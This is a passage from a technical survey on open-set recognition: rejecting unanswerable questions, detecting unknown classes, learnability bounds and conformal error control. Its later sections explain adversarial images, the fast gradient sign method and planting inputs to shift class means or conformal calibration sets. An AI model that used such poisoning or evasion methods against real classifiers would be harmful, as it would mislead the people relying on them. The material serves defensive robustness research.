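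*Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested rejection more directly. One of its tasks, absent answer detection, removes the correct option from a multiple-choice question about an image, and the model should then decline to choose. GPT-4V and LLaVA-Next-34B struggled with the paper's tests.

A model could do well on unanswerable questions by declining every time. *Dr. No* (2026) describes how the benchmark guards against this with dual accuracy, which pairs each unanswerable question with an answerable version and gives credit only if the model handles both correctly. If a model answers 80% of the answerable questions correctly and declines 60% of the unanswerable ones, its dual accuracy is between 40% and 60%, depending on how often it fails both questions in a pair.

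*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) applied the same idea to questions about videos. The models rarely chose "none of the above", even when they had known the correct answer before it was removed. They were almost as confident in a wrong option as they had been in the right one. Most did even worse when they had to write a rejection themselves, although Qwen2.5-Omni did so 61.7% of the time. Without a hint that the answer might be missing, nearly all the models detected its absence in about 0% of cases.

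Models do better when the mismatch is more obvious. *MMOOC* (2026) pairs images with questions that do not belong to them and measures how often a model refuses to answer. The scores below are out of 100.

| Model | Yes/no questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 77 | 86 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 45 | 73 | 82 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 32 | 66 | 70 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67 | 76 | 89 |
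| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 | 66 | 79 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Refusal rates depend heavily on the question format. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 79% of the mismatched open-ended questions but only 2% of the yes/no ones, perhaps because "no" seems a reasonable answer to a question about something that isn't in the picture. The older GPT-4o also refused more often than Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude-Opus-4.6 in every format. However, these scores do not penalise needless refusals, and recognising a mismatched question is a different problem from recognising that an object, such as a raccoon, belongs to a class with no label.

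### What broad pretraining contributes

Pretraining helps in two ways. A developer can add a class such as "raccoon" by typing its name instead of collecting photographs, and the pretrained features already separate many categories the classifier has no label for. In the *Open Horizons* test described earlier, CLIP separated known from unknown CIFAR-10 classes far better than an ordinary network pretrained on ImageNet. Miller and colleagues tested six classifiers and found that the more accurate ones also tended to be better at detecting images whose class was missing from the labels, as with ordinary networks. They found no such pattern among the object detectors.

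Some of this benefit comes from having already seen the "unknown" classes. In the ImageNet tests by Vaze and colleagues, a pretrained vision transformer did not follow the usual link between accuracy and unknown detection, but its pretraining data had included the classes that the test treated as unknown. Such exposure helps if the objects a system will meet are also common in pretraining data, but the result does not show that the network would detect a truly new kind of object.

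Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tested 37 vision-language models on 30,752 images covering 560 concepts. Newer models did not necessarily recognise more, and a model that improved overall could get worse on some of the seven categories. All 37 did worse on a harder subset of 14,285 images.

### Confident errors on classes close to known ones

Unknown classes that closely resemble known ones, such as an unfamiliar version of a known aircraft, remain hard to detect even with strong features. Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on images without labels. They then took the unknown images that received a softmax probability of at least 90% and measured the share that the system accepted as known.

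On a test with 50 known and 50 unknown aircraft models, replacing an older ResNet50 encoder with DINOv2 raised the share of known images accepted with the right label from 10.1% to 49.5%, but it also raised the share of high-confidence unknowns accepted from 48.4% to 86.9%. This shows that a better encoder doesn't remove the problem. The result is weaker evidence that a better encoder makes the problem worse, because each encoder assigns high confidence to a different set of images and the two systems rejected different shares of known images.

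Their remedy, mentioned earlier, is called EGUR-A. If the classifier predicts "dog", EGUR-A makes four local checks:

- how close the image is to the nearest training dogs
- whether it is clearly closer to dogs than to any other class
- what share of its nearest neighbours are dogs
- how much closer it is to the dog mean than to the next class mean

Each check gives a strength between 0 and 1, and the local risk is 1 minus the lowest strength. A separate residual risk measures how far the image's features lie outside the directions in which known images usually vary. The total risk is

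risk = α × local risk + (1 − α) × residual risk

where α sets the balance between them. The system accepts the image if the risk is below a threshold.

Suppose an image of a raccoon gets strengths of 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, so its local risk is 0.9. With a residual risk of 0.3 and an α of 0.8, the total risk is 0.78, which is above a threshold of 0.6, so the system rejects the image. If EGUR-A averaged the four strengths, the total would be 0.54 and the system would accept it. Using the lowest strength prevents a good result on one check from offsetting a failure on another.

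Chen and colleagues compared methods at thresholds that rejected the same share of known images. ViM, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, also uses a residual distance.

| Test | Known images rejected | High-confidence unknowns accepted: softmax / ViM / EGUR-A | All unknowns accepted: softmax / ViM / EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 41.1 | 26.1 / 24.6 / 19.8 | 9.7 / 12.9 / 11.6 |
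| Aircraft | 69.8 | 32.6 / 9.7 / 7.1 | 11.6 / 7.8 / 8.8 |
| ImageNet, hard unknowns | 23.8 | 84.7 / 36.0 / 33.6 | 24.1 / 11.6 / 12.7 |

EGUR-A accepted the fewest high-confidence unknowns in every test, but it was never the best method on unknowns as a whole. On the birds, plain softmax accepted fewer unknowns overall. The main measure also puts softmax at a disadvantage because it counts only high-confidence errors. The softmax thresholds were above 90%, so every unknown image that softmax accepted was counted, while EGUR-A could also accept unknown images with lower confidence, which were not.

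The lead over ViM is modest. On ImageNet it is 2.4 percentage points in the main results but 1.0 in the paper's supplement, where ViM scores better. The residual distance alone scored 32.3% in the supplement, slightly better than EGUR-A.

The low error rates also come with many wrong rejections. In the aircraft test, EGUR-A rejected seven in ten known images and correctly labelled only 27%. A developer could loosen the threshold, but the system would then accept more unknown aircraft as known.

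EGUR-A's rule for choosing α uses no unknown images, but Chen and colleagues justify one step of the rule by its effect on the unknown aircraft. They therefore tried the rule on car models, which they had not used to design it. It picked the best of the five values they tested, but the system still accepted 38% of the high-confidence unknown cars as known. EGUR-A also leaves the encoder unchanged, so it cannot correct overlapping features.

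### Adding concepts without retraining

Typing a new label works for "raccoon" but not for a particular dog named Timi, because the model has never linked that name to any image. Personalised assistants need to recognise individuals like Timi. Hong, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization*, describe two earlier approaches. MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA train a small set of extra parameters for each concept, while RAP, R2P and PeKit store information about it in an external memory without changing the model's weights. Both approaches require the user to register every new concept by hand.

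Hong and colleagues built TAME-O to discover concepts during conversations. When a user sends a photograph and a question, it works as follows:

1. It locates the object in the photograph.
2. It compares the image and text with the stored memories of each concept, giving recent memories more weight.
3. It passes the three closest concepts and the latest conversation to a multimodal language model, which decides whether the object is one of them or something new.
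4. It adds the new information to an existing concept or creates another one.
5. Every ten turns, it looks for pairs of stored concepts that are really the same and merges them.

The weighting helps when a concept changes over time. For example, a memory of Timi as a puppy counts for less than last week's photograph of him fully grown. Adding a concept cannot cause catastrophic forgetting because the language model's parameters never change.

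Using the Qwen3.5-9B model, TAME-O assigned 72.2% of conversation turns to the right concept in a test with 30 pets, people and objects. In a harder test with 45 concepts, including groups of three pets of the same breed, it assigned 71.5% correctly. A baseline that Hong and colleagues built, which matches each object to the closest stored concept if the similarity exceeds a threshold, scored 34.6% on the first test and 31.6% on the second.

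Most of the gain came from letting the language model make the decision. When Hong and colleagues replaced that step with a similarity threshold, accuracy fell to 51.1% and 46.3%. Removing the extra weight on recent memories lowered accuracy by only 2.5 and 4.9 points.

The test is probably easier than everyday use. It presents all the conversations about one concept before moving on to the next, and TAME-O can use the latest turns, which usually concern the same object. The scoring is also lenient, because if the assistant has mistakenly stored Timi as two dogs, a later match to either one counts as correct.

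Duplicates still matter to the user because they split one dog's history across several records. In one failure, TAME-O stored a familiar dog as a new one after the dog got muddy. In the harder test, merging reduced duplicates from 22.0% to 13.8% of the turns that returned to a familiar concept. Nearly all the merges were correct, but the system has no direct way to undo a wrong one. If it merges two similar dogs, its memories of them stay mixed until newer conversations gradually correct the record.

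## Can the rejection of unknown classes be guaranteed, even against an attacker?

Researchers can prove that a classifier will learn to reject unknown classes, but only under assumptions about how those classes differ from the known ones. An attacker can choose inputs that break these assumptions.

### What a bounded region leaves open

A guarantee for an open-set classifier could mean that the region of inputs it accepts is bounded, that it accepts few unknown inputs in ordinary use, or that it rejects unknown inputs an attacker has designed to be accepted. The first does not ensure either of the others.

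The earlier one-feature rule that accepts every input between 0 and 4 as a dog has zero open-space risk when r is 1, but it still accepts any unknown fox with a feature value between 3 and 4.

If the unknown animals are raccoons with features around 9, the rule rejects every one, but an attacker can still get a raccoon accepted by editing the photograph. Suppose the feature is calculated from 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, by adding the brightness of some and subtracting that of others. Image files usually store brightness in steps of 1/255. Changing 1,530 pixels by one step each, in the direction that lowers the sum, moves the feature from 9 to 3, and a person would hardly notice the difference.

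### An error bound for unknown classes

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, gave the first error bound for open-set recognition that requires no test inputs during training. They measure the risk as

risk = (1 − α) × R_known + α × R_unknown

where R_known and R_unknown are the average losses on known and unknown inputs, and α is the weight given to unknown ones.

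Training includes no unknown inputs, so they use artificial points instead:

1. Scatter points over the feature space, for example evenly.
2. Estimate how dense the known training data are around each point, compared with the artificial points.
3. Treat a point as unknown if this ratio is below a threshold τ.
4. Train a classifier with an extra "unknown" output on the real and artificial data together.

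If dogs fill the interval from 0 to 4 and the artificial points run from −20 to 20, 90% of the points count as unknown. A classifier that learns to accept only 0 to 4 will reject any unknown class outside that interval. The proof assumes that some available classifier can separate known from unknown inputs perfectly, which would be false if foxes fell between 3 and 4.

Under this and several technical assumptions, the bound limits how far the learned classifier's risk can exceed the lowest achievable risk. The bound's main term shrinks at a rate close to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so quadrupling the examples would roughly halve it. Ordinary closed-set learning has a similar rate.

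A second term in the bound depends on how many artificial points fall where known inputs are rare but possible. More training data does not reduce this term. Lowering τ does, but can also increase the main term.

Fang and colleagues turned the theory into a program, AOSR, which replaces the proof's density estimate with a faster outlier detector. When the known classes were handwritten digits and the unknown inputs were letters, noisy digits and pure noise, AOSR had an average F-measure of 0.910. With the proof's density estimate, it was 0.855. On CIFAR-10 with six known classes, AOSR reached 0.705, compared with 0.600 for softmax. The bound is relative to the best available classifier, so it does not guarantee a low error on any particular dataset.

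### Why overlap defeats a learner

The 2021 paper left open what happens without perfect separation. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, calling the earlier assumptions "very strong and unpractical". They define detection as learnable if a single training method, given only examples of known classes, approaches the lowest achievable risk as it gets more examples. The same method must do this for every combination of known and unknown distributions under consideration.

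Suppose dogs' values on some feature are spread evenly from 0 to 4, and all foxes' values fall between 3 and 4. A classifier that accepts everything between 3 and 4 as a dog will accept every fox, but one that rejects everything in that range will reject a quarter of the dogs.

| Share of inputs that are foxes | Risk if 3 to 4 is accepted | Risk if 3 to 4 is rejected | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
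| 5% | 0.05 | 0.24 | Accept |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | Either |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 | Reject |

The better choice depends on how common foxes will be, which can't be learned from photographs of dogs. A learner trained on the same dogs produces the same rule in every row, so that rule cannot be right in all of them. Knowing the share of unknown inputs would not be enough either. If the unknown animals were otters between 0 and 1, the training data would be the same, but the classifier would need to consider rejecting a different interval.

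Fang and colleagues proved that such overlap makes detection unlearnable if one available classifier makes no errors on known inputs and another makes none on unknown inputs. With a single known class, a classifier that accepts everything meets the first condition, and one that rejects everything meets the second. If there are several known classes and they overlap, no classifier can name every known input correctly, so the first condition fails. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection may then be learnable in some cases.

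Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar impossibility results for AUROC, even though it does not depend on how common unknown inputs are. In the example, the best score for detecting foxes ranks the interval from 3 to 4 lowest, and the best score for otters ranks 0 to 1 lowest. Each has an AUROC of 0.875. For an equal mixture of foxes and otters, no score has an AUROC above 0.75, so no single score can be best for both animals.

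Even without overlap, detection may not be learnable. A training set of 1,000 dogs with values between 0 and 4 still leaves gaps between those values, and an unknown class could lie entirely in the gaps. The 2022 paper proved an impossibility result of this kind for families of classifiers with limited complexity, which generally include neural networks of a fixed size. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that the problem remains without any limit on complexity, even if the number of examples needed is allowed to vary with the data. This disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper.

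### A minimum gap makes detection learnable

Rejection can be guaranteed if every unknown input lies more than some distance τ from every possible known input. (This τ is a distance, unlike the one in the 2021 bound.) Garov and Chaudhuri describe a learner that accepts a point only if no unknown class consistent with the assumptions could occur there. Under the distance assumption, it accepts everything within τ of a training example and never accepts an unknown input. With dogs at 1, 2 and 3 and a τ of 1, it accepts 0 to 4. It rejects fewer dogs as it gets more training examples.

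The radius r in the definition of open-space risk is arbitrary, but this result shows that if r is no larger than the true gap between known and unknown inputs, a classifier that accepts nothing in open space never accepts an unknown input. However, we cannot determine the size of that gap from known examples alone.

If the known data also fit within a region of limited width, Garov and Chaudhuri can state in advance how many examples are enough, but that number may be far too large to collect. Four intervals of length 1 cover the range from 0 to 4 for one feature, while a similar grid for 100 features has 4^100 cells, or about 10^60. A worst-case guarantee must allow for known inputs in any of these cells, although real data usually occupy much less of the space.

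The 2022 paper gives two other positive results:

- When developers have only a finite number of known datasets in mind and the feature space is bounded, detection is learnable exactly when one classifier can come arbitrarily close to the lowest error on the known inputs and on every possible unknown distribution at once.
- When known and unknown inputs do not overlap, a sufficiently large network can learn detection if the feature space contains only finitely many points.

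Digital images technically satisfy the second condition, because there are only about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. But we can't tell from such a large number whether a practical training set is enough.

Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable under suitable conditions when unknown images differ clearly from known ones in both content and style. Whether detection is feasible for similar classes remains open. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work better than the worst-case theory implies because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties.

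### Error control for any distribution

Conformal methods control some errors without assuming a particular distribution. They compare a new input with known examples kept out of training, called calibration examples. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use a score that is lower for more unusual inputs and calculate

p = (1 + number of calibration examples with the same or a lower score) / (n + 1)

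where n is the number of calibration examples. If 3 of 99 calibration dogs score as low as a new photograph, p is 0.04. A system that rejects inputs with a p of 0.05 or less will wrongly reject at most 5% of known inputs on average, provided that they come from the same distribution as the calibration examples.

The guarantee does not limit how many unknown inputs the system accepts. A system that assigned random scores would satisfy it while accepting about 95% of raccoons. The limit on the error rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a developer with an unlucky set may exceed it. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter version that holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, but it sometimes detects fewer outliers.

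They also show how to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of known inputs among those the system rejects. This matters when people must label every rejected photograph. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. It then rejects the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

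The procedure needs a large calibration set. With 99 calibration examples, no p-value can be below 0.01. If m is 1,000 and q is 10%, the procedure therefore rejects either nothing or at least 100 inputs. With 9,999 calibration examples, it could reject a single input.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the p-values depend on each other because they use the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still works despite this dependence, but some other tests do not. For example, with three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, a standard test for whether a batch contains any outliers gives a false alarm about 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

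*Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) extends these methods by developing p-values for conditional novelties and proving them valid for finite samples. Validity again limits false alarms but does not limit missed novelties.

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses unseen classes more directly. Conformal classifiers often return a set of possible labels, such as "dog or frog", that should contain the correct one at least 90% of the time. Standard versions cannot include a label they have never seen. In one theoretical example, half of new inputs belong to unseen classes, so the sets contain the correct label at most 50% of the time.

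Xie and colleagues add a "joker" label, which stands for any unseen class. A raccoon might get the set "dog or joker". The set contains the correct label, or the joker if the class is unseen, at the intended average rate. This does not guarantee that the system detects most new classes. If 3% of inputs belong to unseen classes and the system is allowed to miss 10% of correct labels overall, it could miss every new class and stay within the limit. The method also assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint distribution. An attacker's inputs would generally violate that assumption.

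### Similar features from very different images

Guarantees about feature space do not carry over to images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which a network might reduce to 1,000 logits. If the network were linear, at least 149,528 independent directions of change would leave every logit the same. Real networks are not linear, but they also map many different images to similar features. A strict distance limit in feature space can therefore still accept images that differ greatly, as with the earlier projection that dropped a feature.

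Bendale and Boult measured open-space risk in feature space because an image altered by an attacker may have almost the same pixels as a training image. Their proof for OpenMax covers only the space of activation vectors, so it does not limit which images can produce a vector that OpenMax accepts.

*One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (Jang and Kim, 2020) also defines open space using a network's hidden features. It counts an accepted point as open space only if the point's score is more than a set margin below the score of every training example of the class. Suppose the dog score rises steadily with a single feature, and the training dogs are at 1, 2 and 3. An input at 100 is 97 units from the nearest dog, but it scores higher than all of them, so it is not in open space. Low open-space risk under this definition therefore does not limit how far an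 accepted input can be from the training examples, even in feature space.

### Fooling images and adversarial images

Fooling images are artificial pictures that people would not recognise as any known class but a network labels with high confidence. The OpenMax test used 15,000 of them, made with an evolutionary algorithm or by repeatedly adjusting pixels to raise a class score. Bendale and Boult report that OpenMax rejected them very well. In one example, softmax gave "baseball" a probability of 1.0, while OpenMax gave it 0.00.

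Across the whole test, OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the unmodified network, which never rejected anything. That figure is net of the known images that OpenMax wrongly rejected. The test contained 30,000 fooling and unknown images that a classifier should reject.

The fooling images were designed to raise the score of one class, not to get past OpenMax. Bendale and Boult argue that an attacker would also have to reproduce the usual pattern of scores for the other 999 classes, but they did not test such an attack.

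Adversarial images are real images with small changes that make a network give the wrong answer. In one example, almost invisible changes made a network label a hammerhead shark "scuba diver". OpenMax rejected the image, giving "unknown" a probability of 0.49, and after slight blurring it labelled the image "hammerhead" with a probability of 0.79. Bendale and Boult expected OpenMax to fail when the attacker's false label is closely related to the true one, such as "great white shark" for a hammerhead. They left adversarial images out of their main experiments because the result would depend on which ones they chose.

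Later work found serious weaknesses. *Open-set Adversarial Defense* (2020) reports that attacks reduced accuracy on known classes from 96.0% to 31.8%. The AUROC for detecting unknown classes fell from 81.2% to 51.5%, close to guessing. On adversarial images, apparently with the paper's proposed defence, accuracy was 88.2% and AUROC was 79.1%. That accuracy is still 7.8 percentage points lower than on clean images without the defence, and the comparison doesn't show how the defence affects accuracy on clean images.

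The same paper argues that open-set methods fail on adversarial images and that standard adversarial defences do not identify unknown classes. It therefore proposes a defence meant to resist adversarial images and also identify unknown classes.

*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that earlier studies had shown OpenMax to be vulnerable. It examines attacks on scores that measure how familiar an input looks to the network, assuming the attacker knows all the network's parameters. One of these attacks, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction moves the score the way the attacker wants, much like the raccoon example. The attacker can make an unknown input look familiar or a known one look unfamiliar. The second attack would fill the labelling pool with known images.

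A defence that stops some attacks may not stop others. For example, it may work against images designed to fool an ordinary network but fail against images designed to fool the defended one.

### Planted inputs in the learning step

An open-world system gives attackers another opportunity, because the inputs it rejects may become training data. An attack can work even if all the labels are correct. In the earlier NNO example, the distance limit was 2 and three raccoon photographs had a mean of (2.5, 3). NNO rejects an unknown animal at (2.5, 5.5), which is 2.5 units from that mean. Suppose an attacker adds three unusual but genuine raccoon photographs with a mean of (2.5, 5). The raccoon mean moves to (2.5, 4), which is 1.5 units from the unknown animal, so NNO now accepts the animal as a raccoon.

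A system that learns without human labels may be easier to manipulate. Jafarzadeh and colleagues' system accepts a group of 20 images as a new class if they look consistent enough, so an attacker could try to create a class with 20 similar images. If a system uses web search, an attacker could also publish misleading pictures under the name of the class.

Planted examples can also weaken conformal error control, which assumes clean calibration data. In the earlier example, 3 of 99 calibration dogs scored as low as the new photograph, so p was 0.04. If an attacker adds five images that score equally low to the calibration set, p rises to 9/105, or 0.086. With a 5% limit, the system then accepts a photograph it would otherwise have rejected.

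These calculations show which attacks are possible but don't measure how often they succeed. The experiments on growing classifiers described earlier measured accidental errors rather than deliberate contamination. BUILD, Gupta and colleagues' system, stores no old examples for an attacker to corrupt and was about as accurate as MORE, but that comparison did not test resistance to planted inputs.

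Stricter checks on new classes are another possible defence, but they can slow learning even when nobody is attacking. In a test by Jafarzadeh and colleagues with 50 unknown classes, the strict check scored 0.05 lower than the loose one. The result does not show how many planted groups either check would catch.
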